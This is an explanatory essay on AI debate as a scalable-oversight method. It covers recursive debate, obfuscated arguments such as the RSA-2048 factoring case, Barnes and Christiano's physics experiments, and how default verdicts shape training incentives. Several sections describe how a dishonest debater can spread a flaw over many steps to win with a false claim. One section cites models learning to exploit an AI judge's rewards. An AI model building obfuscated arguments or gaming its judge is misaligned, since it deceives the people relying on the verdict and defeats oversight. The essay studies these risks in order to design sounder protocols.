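# Burden of proof in AI debate when no one can point to the flaw

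## How can a debater know that an argument is wrong without knowing where?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, usually a human, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to a line of research called scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems effectively with a small amount of human judgement.

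In the simplest game, both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge decides based on where this one line of argument, chosen by the debaters, ends, without reviewing every consideration for or against each destination.

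The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a wrong digit beforehand, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the pictures. Both debaters chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge, so they could easily find a good reply when one existed. Good replies are harder to find in long arguments.

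### One path through a large argument

For long arguments, theorists study a stricter, recursive game. One debater, the proposer, makes and defends a claim, and the other, the objector, disputes it.

1. The proposer divides the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Taken together the answers must imply the claim.
2. The objector picks one subclaim whose answer it alleges to be false.
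3. The proposer divides that subclaim in the same way, the objector picks again, and so on down.
4. Once they reach a subclaim small enough for the judge to check directly, the judge checks that one and nothing else.

The division into subclaims is called the decomposition, and each small subclaim at the bottom is called a leaf. If every division has q parts (the width) and there are d divisions before a leaf (the depth), the full argument has q^d leaves, and the debate reaches one of them.

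Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with counting primes. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. It must say how many lie in each half of the range, and its two figures must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of the proposer's must be wrong. The objector picks that half, the proposer splits it again, and after ten halvings the two sides disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. The same debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes a hundred halvings, and the judge still does only some addition and one test.

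In the version of the game described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the proposer wins if its answer at the leaf matches the judge's, and otherwise the objector wins. So as long as the proposer's answers are consistent at each division, the objector can win only by reaching a false leaf, even if it is right that the original claim is false. If it picks a true subclaim, the proposer can answer truthfully from there down, match the judge at the leaf, and win with a false claim at the top.

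### What unlimited computing power buys

The rule works well for debaters that can compute anything. If the claim is false and the proposer's answers imply it, at least one of those answers must be false. This holds at every level, so the objector can always find a false subclaim and pick it. If the claim is true, a proposer that always answers truthfully cannot lose, because every leaf is true.

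Irving and colleagues used the same reasoning to prove that debate, played perfectly before a judge with modest computing power, can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation runs. One of these problems is finding perfect play in a version of Go that limits the number of moves.

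A judge may need to read very little to decide a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits that a judge has to read when both debaters are all-powerful. In one of their constructions, the proposer writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the objector points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's address, output and two inputs, a total of log₂(size) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The judge checks only that gate, so if the objector points to the wrong one, the judge finds no error and rules for the proposer.

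In that construction, the proposer has written out the whole computation, so an objector with limited computing power can still find the bad gate by recomputing it gate by gate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) built on this with protocols in which the honest debater, the one arguing for the true answer, can win with a realistic amount of computation even against a liar with unlimited computation. These protocols require somebody to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge.

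Recursion was supposed to spare the debaters from writing out a whole argument. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an argument of t steps, each of which unfolds into t further steps that a human can check. The full argument has t² steps. In a recursive debate the proposer writes only 2t, because it unfolds only the step that the objector picks. If t is 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the objector has to pick before any step has been unfolded. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, the objector must unfold them all, which takes as much work as writing out the full argument.

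Two equally strong debaters can both be unable to find the flaw because, as Li and colleagues observe, working out which subproblem is flawed may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. Running the same network on both sides therefore does not help here. Irving and colleagues suggested it in 2018 because a much stronger liar might say things its opponent could not refute.

### The factoring example

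Prime numbers provide the clearest example of how a debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. If N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2 to the power N − 1 by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. This proves that 91 can be factored but doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a related but more reliable check, runs quickly on numbers with thousands of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast method for factoring such numbers, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on this difference in speed.

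Now suppose a proposer claims that 91 is prime. Any composite number has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, so the proposer needs to cover only the numbers from 2 to 9. It makes four subclaims: no factor among 2 and 3, none among 4 and 5, none among 6 and 7, and none among 8 and 9. The objector knows from its test that one of these is false, but nothing in their wording shows which. 91 is small enough that the objector can check them all.

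When an argument is about the factors of a large number, a debater can know that it is wrong without being able to say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this situation for RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. The dishonest debater makes two subclaims, that the number has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. It chooses X so that a factor seems about equally likely on either side. The honest debater can reply only that one of the subclaims must be wrong and that it does not know which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, with q intervals instead of two, each of which is divided further.

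An objector who could reliably name the false interval could factor the number. Naming it once might be easier than finding the factor, but the game requires it repeatedly. Each time the objector named the false interval out of 1,024, the proposer would divide that interval into 1,024 smaller ones, and the objector would name the false one again. The square root of RSA-2048 has about 1,024 binary digits, and each answer fixes roughly ten of them, so after about a hundred rounds a single candidate would remain, and it would be a factor.

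An objector that cannot factor the number has to guess where the flaw is. Suppose the proposer divides the range up to the square root into 1,024 intervals that look equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that each contains none. One of these claims is false, and a blind guess finds it about once in 1,024 debates. The objector's chance of winning is even lower, because with RSA-2048 a correct first guess leads only to another division and another guess. Under the classic rule, the judge will therefore almost always accept the claim that the number is prime, although both debaters know that it is composite.

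In this example, the objector might succeed by showing the judge the primality test. An honest debater could perhaps convince the judge that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than a search for factors, and Barnes and Christiano say they do not expect this example to trouble debate in practice. They offered it as a simplified version of a problem that human debaters in their experiments had run into with physics questions. But the classic rule doesn't allow for such evidence, because it requires the objector to point to a specific false leaf, and proving that some leaf must be false is not enough.

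Outside mathematics, the objector's evidence is often harder to present. Barnes and Christiano point to experts who know an answer because they have seen many similar problems, or because they think in concepts that make the reasoning short. The proposer can argue through quite different steps, to which the expert's experience doesn't apply. The expert may then be right to be confident that the conclusion is false, but no better able than anyone else to tell which of two hundred steps is wrong. An error that a debater has reason to think is in the argument but cannot place in any step is an unlocated flaw. If the claim is false and neither debater can feasibly find the error, the argument is an obfuscated argument.

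### A refutation that exists and stays out of reach

Three facts about a false claim are easy to confuse: the argument for it contains a flaw, a short refutation of it exists, and the honest debater can find that refutation.

In the recursive game, every flawed argument has a short refutation. If a claim is false and its subclaims together imply it, at least one subclaim must be false. The same holds at each level, so some path of d picks ends at a false leaf, even when the tree has billions of leaves. For RSA-2048 the refutation is even shorter, since it is just one of the prime factors, which the judge could check with a single division.

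The guarantee depends on each leaf being plainly true or false, which is not the case in some arguments. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation with random noise, where a dishonest proposer can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. The argument is misleading as a whole but contains no false step. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle random steps by making the proposer state a probability for each, which the objector can challenge, and by having the two debaters draw the outcome together.

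It is harder to show that a debater can find a refutation than to show that one exists. The early theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any refutation that exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a theorem that the proposer has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct does not imply that anyone can find the strategy. They also doubt that an advanced AI's advantage would lie in raw computing power, and expect it to come mostly from what the system has learned about the world. In their model, the debaters do not know in advance how the judge will rule and must learn it from one verdict per question. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes.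 So a debater may miss a refutation because the search is too long, as in factoring, or because it has not yet learned what the judge would count as one.

The judge in such a debate must rule without an exhibited refutation, which is a specific false step that the objector names and the judge can confirm. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the matter stays unsettled. The default verdict is the judge's ruling when the objector has exhibited no refutation and nobody has checked the full argument. The classic game puts the burden on the objector, so its default verdict favours the proposer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same default to the use of a trained system, where people trust the proposer's output unless the objector points out a flaw.

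In the factoring debate, that default produces a false acceptance, which is a ruling for a false claim. Reversing the default would fix the factoring debate, but it would also let an objector defeat a sound proof by insisting that some step is wrong without being able to say which. A judge who believed the objector would make a false refusal, which is a ruling against a true claim. Which debater should lose when a refutation may exist but neither can produce it?

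## Why can the judge not tell an honest doubt from a bluff?

An honest objector facing an obfuscated argument tells the judge that some step is false but that it doesn't know which. A dishonest debater can bluff by saying the same thing about a sound argument. If the judge could tell the two apart, the judge could believe the honest objectors and ignore the bluffers, and the default verdict would hardly matter. Barnes and Christiano argue that the judge often has no evidence to distinguish them.

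### Two debates that look alike

They compare a debate in which the claim is false with one in which it is true. In each case both debaters know which it is, and only the judge does not. Their conditions for the judge being unable to tell the debates apart are these:

| | False claim, honest objector | True claim, bluffing objector |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility | A few false steps make the argument invalid. | So many steps have to hold together that a few false ones would make the argument invalid. |
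| Size | The argument is too large for a simple search to be likely to find a false step. | The argument is too large for a random search to find a few false steps, if it had any. |
| Objection | The objector doesn't know where the flaw is, and can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. | The objector alleges enough flaws to sink the argument and says it can't tell where they are. |

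One more condition is that, in the debate over the true claim, the honest proposer can't convince the judge that the objector would have shown a flaw if there were one. The objector might in fact have missed it, or the proposer might not know whether the objector would have found it. Or the proposer might know from long experience that errors in this sort of argument come to light quickly, but have no way to get that across in a debate. This condition matters because a proposer who could convince the judge on this point would have a good answer to every bluff.

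When all the conditions hold, the judge sees a long argument, a proposer who says an error is unlikely, and an objector who says there is one somewhere. Checking a few steps barely helps, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument passes, as every step in a sound one does.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano added, based on their own experiments, that dishonest debaters in ordinary-language debates between people can often create this situation while appearing to play honestly.

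### The physics debates

*Writeup* describes the debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics and are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges who knew less physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

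Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of its case. So the group moved to structured rounds, in which each debater makes a few short claims and the debate then narrows to one disputed claim. The group also kept the classic game's default verdict.

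That default caused trouble in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the wrong step. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway, because it is short and compelling, but the group didn't want to rely on that. They wanted the judge to decide one very small claim, because they doubted that weighing two large arguments would work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

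In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side. The group was also recruiting honest debaters at $30 an hour, ideally to train for two months or more. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had five minutes to judge the final round. Some online workers had read carelessly, so the group introduced a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected attentive people who could not work out the physics for themselves.

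By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published example argument trees for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The early divisions don't show which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

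Barnes and Christiano also published parts of two honest trees for comparison. Each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In the largest disagreement at a leaf, one debater put the answer at about 100% and the other put it at 96%. To favour the honest debater at such leaves, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

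An example shows where a figure like that comes from. Suppose the honest debater gives a step a 99.9% chance of being true and the bluffing objector gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic score like the one the group used, the honest answer does better on average only if the step is at least 98.9% likely to be true. Few people can tell 96% from 99% on a physics question they don't understand.

Such small doubts also add up. If an objector grants each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 29%. So a bluffing objector can accept that each step is very likely true and still tell the judge that the argument probably fails.

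None of this was a controlled trial, and Barnes and Christiano do not report how often obfuscated arguments won or how often judges mistook an honest tree for a dishonest one. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in the example trees, the researchers answered that they had not tested this systematically. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the group had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. Barnes was still pessimistic. In mechanics, Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument looked fishy, but in quantum physics would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and the judge would be in that position most of the time.

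The next round of experiments did little to settle the matter. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, initial experiments on debate focused on a reading-comprehension test in which the judge sees only short verified quotes from a text. An honest debater can usually quote the passage that contradicts the lie, so the test rarely involves flaws that nobody can find. The physics trees therefore suggest that obfuscated arguments arise in ordinary subjects, but they are weak evidence about how often.

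### Spreading one error over many leaves

The group's method for building an obfuscated argument starts from the answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on each part. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that the false answer follows easily.

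Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks a proposition A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. The proposer then divides F into two subclaims, "A" and "A implies F", which together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the subclaims must be false: "A implies F" if A is true, and "A" otherwise.

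To defend "A", the proposer picks another such proposition, B, and claims "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". It divides "A implies F" in the same way, using a third proposition, C. There are now four leaves, and exactly one is false:

| If it happens that | the one false leaf is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
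| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

If the three propositions are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round of divisions doubles the number of leaves and halves that chance. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one, and an objector who knows only that F is false has to guess which one it is.

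A sound argument can have the same form. Suppose a proposer splits a true claim T into "B implies T" and "(B implies T) implies T". Both subclaims are true, whether or not B is true. If T were false, one of them would be false, and the objector would need to know whether B is true to say which. So someone who doesn't already know whether T is true can learn nothing from the form of the argument.

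This is easy in logic, because any proposition with even odds will do. In physics, the debater has to find subclaims that are relevant and sound natural, and about which the opponent has no useful hunch. An opponent who picks the false half 50% of the time at each of ten divisions reaches the false leaf in about one debate in a thousand, but one whose hunches are right 90% of the time reaches it in 35% of debates. Nobody has shown that debaters can keep their opponents close to 50% on most real questions.

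An argument with several errors may be no easier to refute. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which both debaters know how many numbers in a large interval have some property, but have only rough estimates for its parts. The proposer overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. The objector can't tell which half is worse, so it picks one at random, and that half contains only about half of the excess. If the proposer overstated the total by 16, the expected excess after ten picks is 1/64. If the estimates are fairly accurate, the proposer's figure for the final small interval is probably correct. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the objector could count each half exactly, so it never had to guess.

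### How much an objector's silence is worth

If the objector exhibits no flaw, the judge should become more confident in the claim only to the extent that the objector would have found one. Let π be the probability, before the debate, that the claim is false. Let s be the probability that the objector would find and show the flaw if the claim were false. Assume also that nobody can exhibit a flaw in the argument for a true claim. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is false when the objector has shown no flaw is

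π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If half of 2,000 debates are about false claims, π is 0.5. An objector with an s of 0.9 exposes 900 of the false claims and misses 100, which leaves 1,100 unrefuted claims, about 9% of them false. If s is 1/1,024, as it is for an objector guessing among the leaves of the ten-round argument, the objector exposes about one false claim. Almost 50% of the unrefuted claims are then false, and the judge has learned practically nothing. When π is 0.5, an objector would need to catch about 99% of false claims for the judge to be 99% sure that an unrefuted claim is true.

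Alleging a flaw without locating it does not change these figures. If honest and bluffing objectors both always do this, the judge is equally likely to hear the allegation whether the claim is true or false.

So the judge needs to know s, which varies from one argument to the next. An objector might find almost any error in a short proof but have almost no chance of finding one in the factoring argument. The proposer benefits if the judge thinks s is high, because silence then counts in its favour, while the objector benefits if the judge thinks s is low. A dishonest proposer has a further advantage because it can choose subclaims that make s low in fact. General trust in the objector's ability is not enough. Even in mathematics, as Barnes and Christiano note, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

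### Looking for a difference

The judge can't identify an obfuscated argument just from the fact that nobody reached the answer that way, because honest debaters also argue in ways that don't match how they reached their answers. An expert may have used intuitions and shortcuts, but in a debate the expert has to justify those to the judge or set out the whole argument without them.

Length is no better as a sign, because honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to hold. One of the honest trees, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of its nodes, because the person who wrote it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available. The debater would then have had to restructure part of the argument. Honest arguments are sometimes slightly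 flawed, so a judge who punished every weak step would punish them too.

A reader of the post noticed that in one of the trees, the honest objector had spread its doubt equally over the steps, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. An honest objector should do this if it can't locate the flaw. But a bluffing objector can do the same without losing anything, so this pattern doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

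Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The researchers agreed that this works and thought it close to how one would run debate in practice, but it gives up what recursion was meant to provide.

The most promising suggestion was to let the debaters argue about how the argument is constructed. An objector that suspects the proposer has divided the claim in a way that hides the error can say so, and the two can debate whether anyone would be able to find a flaw in subclaims of this kind. The researchers called this the obvious next step, and it would probably work for the factoring example. In general, though, an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge. Even if the honest debater isn't fooled, it still has to explain to the judge what is odd about the argument.

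*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a version of this that relies less on persuasion. When the proposer divides a claim, the objector may give it related problems whose solutions the objector planted while making them. In the factoring case, the objector could multiply two large primes and ask the proposer which interval contains a factor of the product. If the proposer can't answer, the judge learns that s is low for this kind of subclaim and that silence about it means little. The approach succeeds in some of the post's examples and fails in others. It also requires problems with solutions that can be planted, and it is hard to see how an objector would create one for a claim about the effects of a new law, for example.

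### What experts know and can't argue

Barnes described to Filan a dispute in which both debaters argue from experience. One says that tracking energy is a better way to solve a certain physics problem than adding up forces. It has no logical argument for this, only that it has tried many problems and energy worked better. The other replies that it has also tried many problems and forces worked better.

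The recursive game could in principle settle this if the debaters knew how well the first debater's approach did on each example it had learned from. The first debater would state how well the approach did on each half of the examples, its opponent would challenge whichever figure was false, and they would keep dividing until they reached a single example. But a debater that has learned a rule of thumb efficiently will not have kept a record of how the rule did on each example. Neither side can then say which half contains the error, so trying to justify a doubt about a flaw no one can locate leads to another argument with the same problem.

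Barnes and Christiano think this covers a great deal of knowledge. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson could check at every step. The 2019 group deliberately left out questions on which debaters could offer only observations. They dropped one about slinky springs because videos clearly showed what happens and none of their debaters could easily find a compelling explanation. But experts also draw on experience when a question does have an explanation, including when they judge that a line of argument is suspicious. The judge can't simply accept such judgements, because a bluffing objector can claim to have them too.

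For this kind of knowledge, Barnes and Christiano looked to a different method, which Barnes calls imitative generalization. It aims to put what a model has learned from its data into a form people can examine, such as a very long written guide. People, helped by AI, judge how plausible a guide is in itself and how well it accounts for the data, and the method searches for the guide that does best on both. In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labelled photographs happens to stand in snow. "A husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is a picture with snow in it" fit the photographs equally well, but a person who knows roughly what dogs are would find the first more plausible. With such a guide to physics, a judge could look up whether energy or forces usually works better, without having to trust either debater's memory. Barnes told Filan that nobody had a version that seemed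 likely to work in practice. The hard part was finding something as easy to train as a neural network that people could still read and understand.

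## What does each default verdict cost?

If the judge can't tell an honest doubt from a bluff, both must get the same ruling. The judge can accept the claim, reject it, declare a draw, or give a probability that it is true. None of these rulings is right for every claim, and debaters will adapt to whichever one they are trained on.

### A thousand claims

Suppose proposers make 1,000 claims, half of them true. The judge can fully check the arguments for 300 of the true claims, but the arguments for the other 200 are too long to check. Objectors can find the flaw in 200 of the false claims but not in the other 300. The judge can therefore settle 500 claims on solid evidence. The other 500 remain unresolved, and the judge can't tell the 200 true ones from the 300 false ones.

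If the judge accepts unresolved claims, it accepts 800 claims in all, of which 300 (37.5%) are false, and refuses no true ones. This ruling favours proposers, whether their long arguments are sound or hide a flaw.

If the judge refuses unresolved claims, there are 200 false refusals and no false acceptances. This benefits objectors, including those who are bluffing. People lose 40% of the true claims, and these are the ones they had the least hope of checking without debate.

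In theory, a draw avoids both errors, but it leaves 500 questions unanswered. If somebody has to act, a draw leads to the same outcome as the judge saying nothing, and it favours the side that would otherwise have lost.

A judge who knew the figures above could say that each unresolved claim has a 40% chance of being true. That would be accurate on average and would show the judge's uncertainty. But anyone acting on the estimate needs a cutoff. Because every claim gets the same estimate, all 500 fall on the same side of the cutoff, and the errors are the same as under acceptance or refusal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the objector state the probabilities instead, which changes what each debater has to know.

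### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability that a claim is false, given everything the judge has seen, including the objector's failure to exhibit a flaw. Let c_A be the cost of a false acceptance and c_R the cost of a false refusal. Accepting the claim costs p × c_A on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × c_R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p < c_R / (c_A + c_R)

If a false acceptance and a false refusal are equally bad, the judge should accept any claim that is less than 50% likely to be false. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the judge should accept only claims that are less than 10% likely to be false.

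In the example, 60% of the unresolved claims are false, so the judge should refuse them. In units of c_R, accepting them costs 300 × 9 = 2,700, and refusing them costs 200. Accepting would cost less only if a false refusal cost more than 1.5 times as much as a false acceptance.

Kaplow (2012) complains in *Burden of Proof* that courts seldom set their standards this way. American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. For a given set of cases, this minimises the number of mistakes, but it treats every mistake as equally bad. Doctors, by contrast, want to be almost certain of a diagnosis before giving a dangerous cancer treatment, but might recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin on a small chance that it helps. Kaplow also points out that an examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist. The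 threshold in debate should likewise depend on what people will do with the claim.

A draw can be the best ruling if it leads to further checking. Suppose a full check would settle the claim, and the effort it takes is half as bad as a false refusal. If a false acceptance is still nine times as bad as a false refusal, the check is worthwhile when p is between about 5.6% and 50%. The judge should accept below that range and refuse above it. For an argument with billions of steps, though, the effort of a full check would far outweigh the harm from either error.

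### What debaters learn from each ruling

Now suppose that developers train the debaters on these rulings. The proposer gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. If the judge gives a probability, the proposer gets that probability. The objector gets whatever is left of the 1. The proposer's rewards are then:

| The claim | Accept by default | Refuse by default | Draw | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
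| True, and the judge checked it in full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True, but too long to check | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.4 |
| False, with a flaw nobody found | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.4 |
| False, and the objector found the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under every default verdict, a long sound argument gets the same reward as an obfuscated one, so none of the verdicts can directly train proposers to prefer the sound argument. They do give debaters different reasons to make an effort.

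A proposer's reward is 1 if its claim is verified, 0 if it is refuted, and r if it is unresolved. A proposer with a false claim gains r by hiding the flaw well enough, and one with a true claim gains 1 − r by finding an argument short enough to check. Accepting by default (r = 1) rewards hiding flaws but not simplifying arguments. Refusing by default (r = 0) does the opposite, and a draw (r = 1/2) rewards both equally.

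The objector's incentive to search for flaws also depends on r. If the claim is false, finding the flaw raises the objector's reward from 1 − r to 1. Under acceptance by default, the objector wins only by finding a flaw, so it has a strong incentive to search. Under refusal by default, it can win by merely asserting that a flaw exists, and finding the flaw adds nothing to its reward. After long training, it might stop finding even flaws it could easily have found at the start. The judge would still refuse those claims, but nobody would learn what was wrong with them.

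If the judge gives a probability and keeps it accurate, r changes as proposers adapt. If they learned to hide the flaw in every false claim, 500 false claims and 200 true ones would be unresolved. An accurate judge would then lower its estimate from 40% to about 29%. Proposers would gain less from hiding a flaw, but also less from making a true claim with a long argument.

Draws cause a further problem when each debater defends its own argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what a developer would need to show to argue that a system trained through debate is safe. They point out that a dishonest debater can force a draw by obfuscating its argument. The honest debater can't find the flaw in the obfuscated argument, and the dishonest one can't find a flaw in the sound argument because it has none.

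A score of ½ is better for the dishonest debater than a loss. The honest debater also gets ½, so training no longer favours the truth. Any small advantage, such as a judge's preference for confident answers, could then push training towards obfuscation. Buhl and colleagues want rules under which a debater who obfuscates loses.

### Why past cases are a poor guide

The threshold is easy to calculate, but p is much harder to know. One could estimate it from past debates in which the truth was later established. But the ruling also changes p, because it influences which claims proposers make and how they argue for them.

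In the example, accepting by default lets through 300 false claims at first, and all 500 once proposers have learned to hide the other 200 flaws.

The judge in that example should have been refusing unresolved claims anyway. But the same thing can happen when the record seems to support acceptance. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 unresolved claims in the record, or 5%, turned out to be false. This is below the 10% threshold, so the judge starts accepting such claims. The record also contains 450 false claims that objectors refuted. If proposers learn to hide flaws like those, the next batch will have 1,450 unresolved claims, 500 of them false, and p will be about 34%. Accepting them will then produce a loss of 4,500 units, compared with 950 for refusing them, although the judge used the right formula and an accurate record.

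The record can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose refusal by default works so well that proposers stop making false claims with hidden flaws. The only unresolved claims are then the 200 true ones, so every refusal in the record looks like a mistake. A judge who calculated p from this record would switch to accepting, and proposers would have a reason to hide flaws again.

Kaplow similarly argues that counting correct and mistaken verdicts is a poor way to judge whether a legal rule works well. If the law deterred all wrongdoing and courts rarely made mistakes, the few people found liable would all be innocent. But every finding of liability would be correct if everyone did wrong and courts picked people at random.

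Kaplow recommends asking how the rule changes what people do. The threat of liability deters harmful acts, but it also discourages useful ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued. In debate, refusing by default deters obfuscation, but it may also discourage proposers from making true claims that they can't support briefly.

Refusal loses fewer true claims if proposers can find shorter arguments. If they could rewrite 80 of the 200 long arguments so that the judge could check them, refusal would lose 120 true claims instead of 200. This may not always be possible, since Buhl and colleagues warn that turning learned rules of thumb into a deductive argument might take a very large tree.

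A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of mistakes it was meant to prevent. Suppose police investigate 100 burglaries and 5% of the investigations end with an innocent person convicted, for a total of five wrongful convictions. A stricter standard reduces the rate to 2%, but burglars fear conviction less and commit 300 burglaries. If police investigate them all, there are six wrongful convictions. Kaplow shows that this can happen, but doesn't suggest that it usually does.

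In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Google DeepMind's alignment team trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers. When the team trained a single model on an AI judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell. A judge that looked reliable early in training would therefore have been a poor guide later. Training through debate reduced the problem. The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments in particular, but it shows that a model can learn to exploit its judge, which is some reason to expect that models could also learn to exploit default verdicts.

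### When refusing one answer means accepting another

On some questions, the judge has no neutral option. In the RSA-2048 debate, suppose the honest debater also defends its own answer, using a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano point out that the dishonest debater can then claim that this proof contains a flaw it can't locate, just as the honest debater does with the factoring argument.

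The number must be either prime or composite, so rejecting one answer means accepting the other. If the rule were to always reject the proposer's claim, the verdict would depend on how somebody had worded the question. A proposer who claimed that the number was prime would get the verdict "composite", and vice versa.

Assigning the burden of proof to an answer makes more sense than assigning it to a debater's role. Suppose an engineer needs a prime number for an encryption key. If the judge wrongly says that a composite number is prime, the key may be insecure or may not work. If the judge wrongly says that a prime is composite, the engineer just has to try another number. The burden should therefore fall on the answer "prime", whoever defends it. If q is the probability that the number is composite, the judge should rule "prime" only when q times the loss from a bad key is less than (1 −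 q) times the loss from trying another number.

When there are more than two possible answers, the best-supported one can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose the judge gives one debater's answer a 40% chance of being right and the other's 25%, with the remaining 35% spread over answers that neither debater defended. The first answer is 1.6 times as likely to be right as the second, but it still has a 60% chance of being wrong.

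Comparing the two sides in this way resembles Cheng's (2013) proposal, in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, that the civil standard of proof is better understood as a ratio of probabilities than as a 50% threshold. This avoids a puzzle about claims with several parts. If a plaintiff must prove two independent facts, each 60% likely, the chance that both are true is only 36%, below the threshold. But each alternative is less likely: 24% that only the first is true, 24% that only the second is, and 16% that neither is.

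This is reasonable for a judge who has to choose one account. A judge who can wait should be more careful, because a claim can beat each rival separately and still be unsafe to act on. At a threshold of 10%, both the 40% answer and the 36% case would fail.

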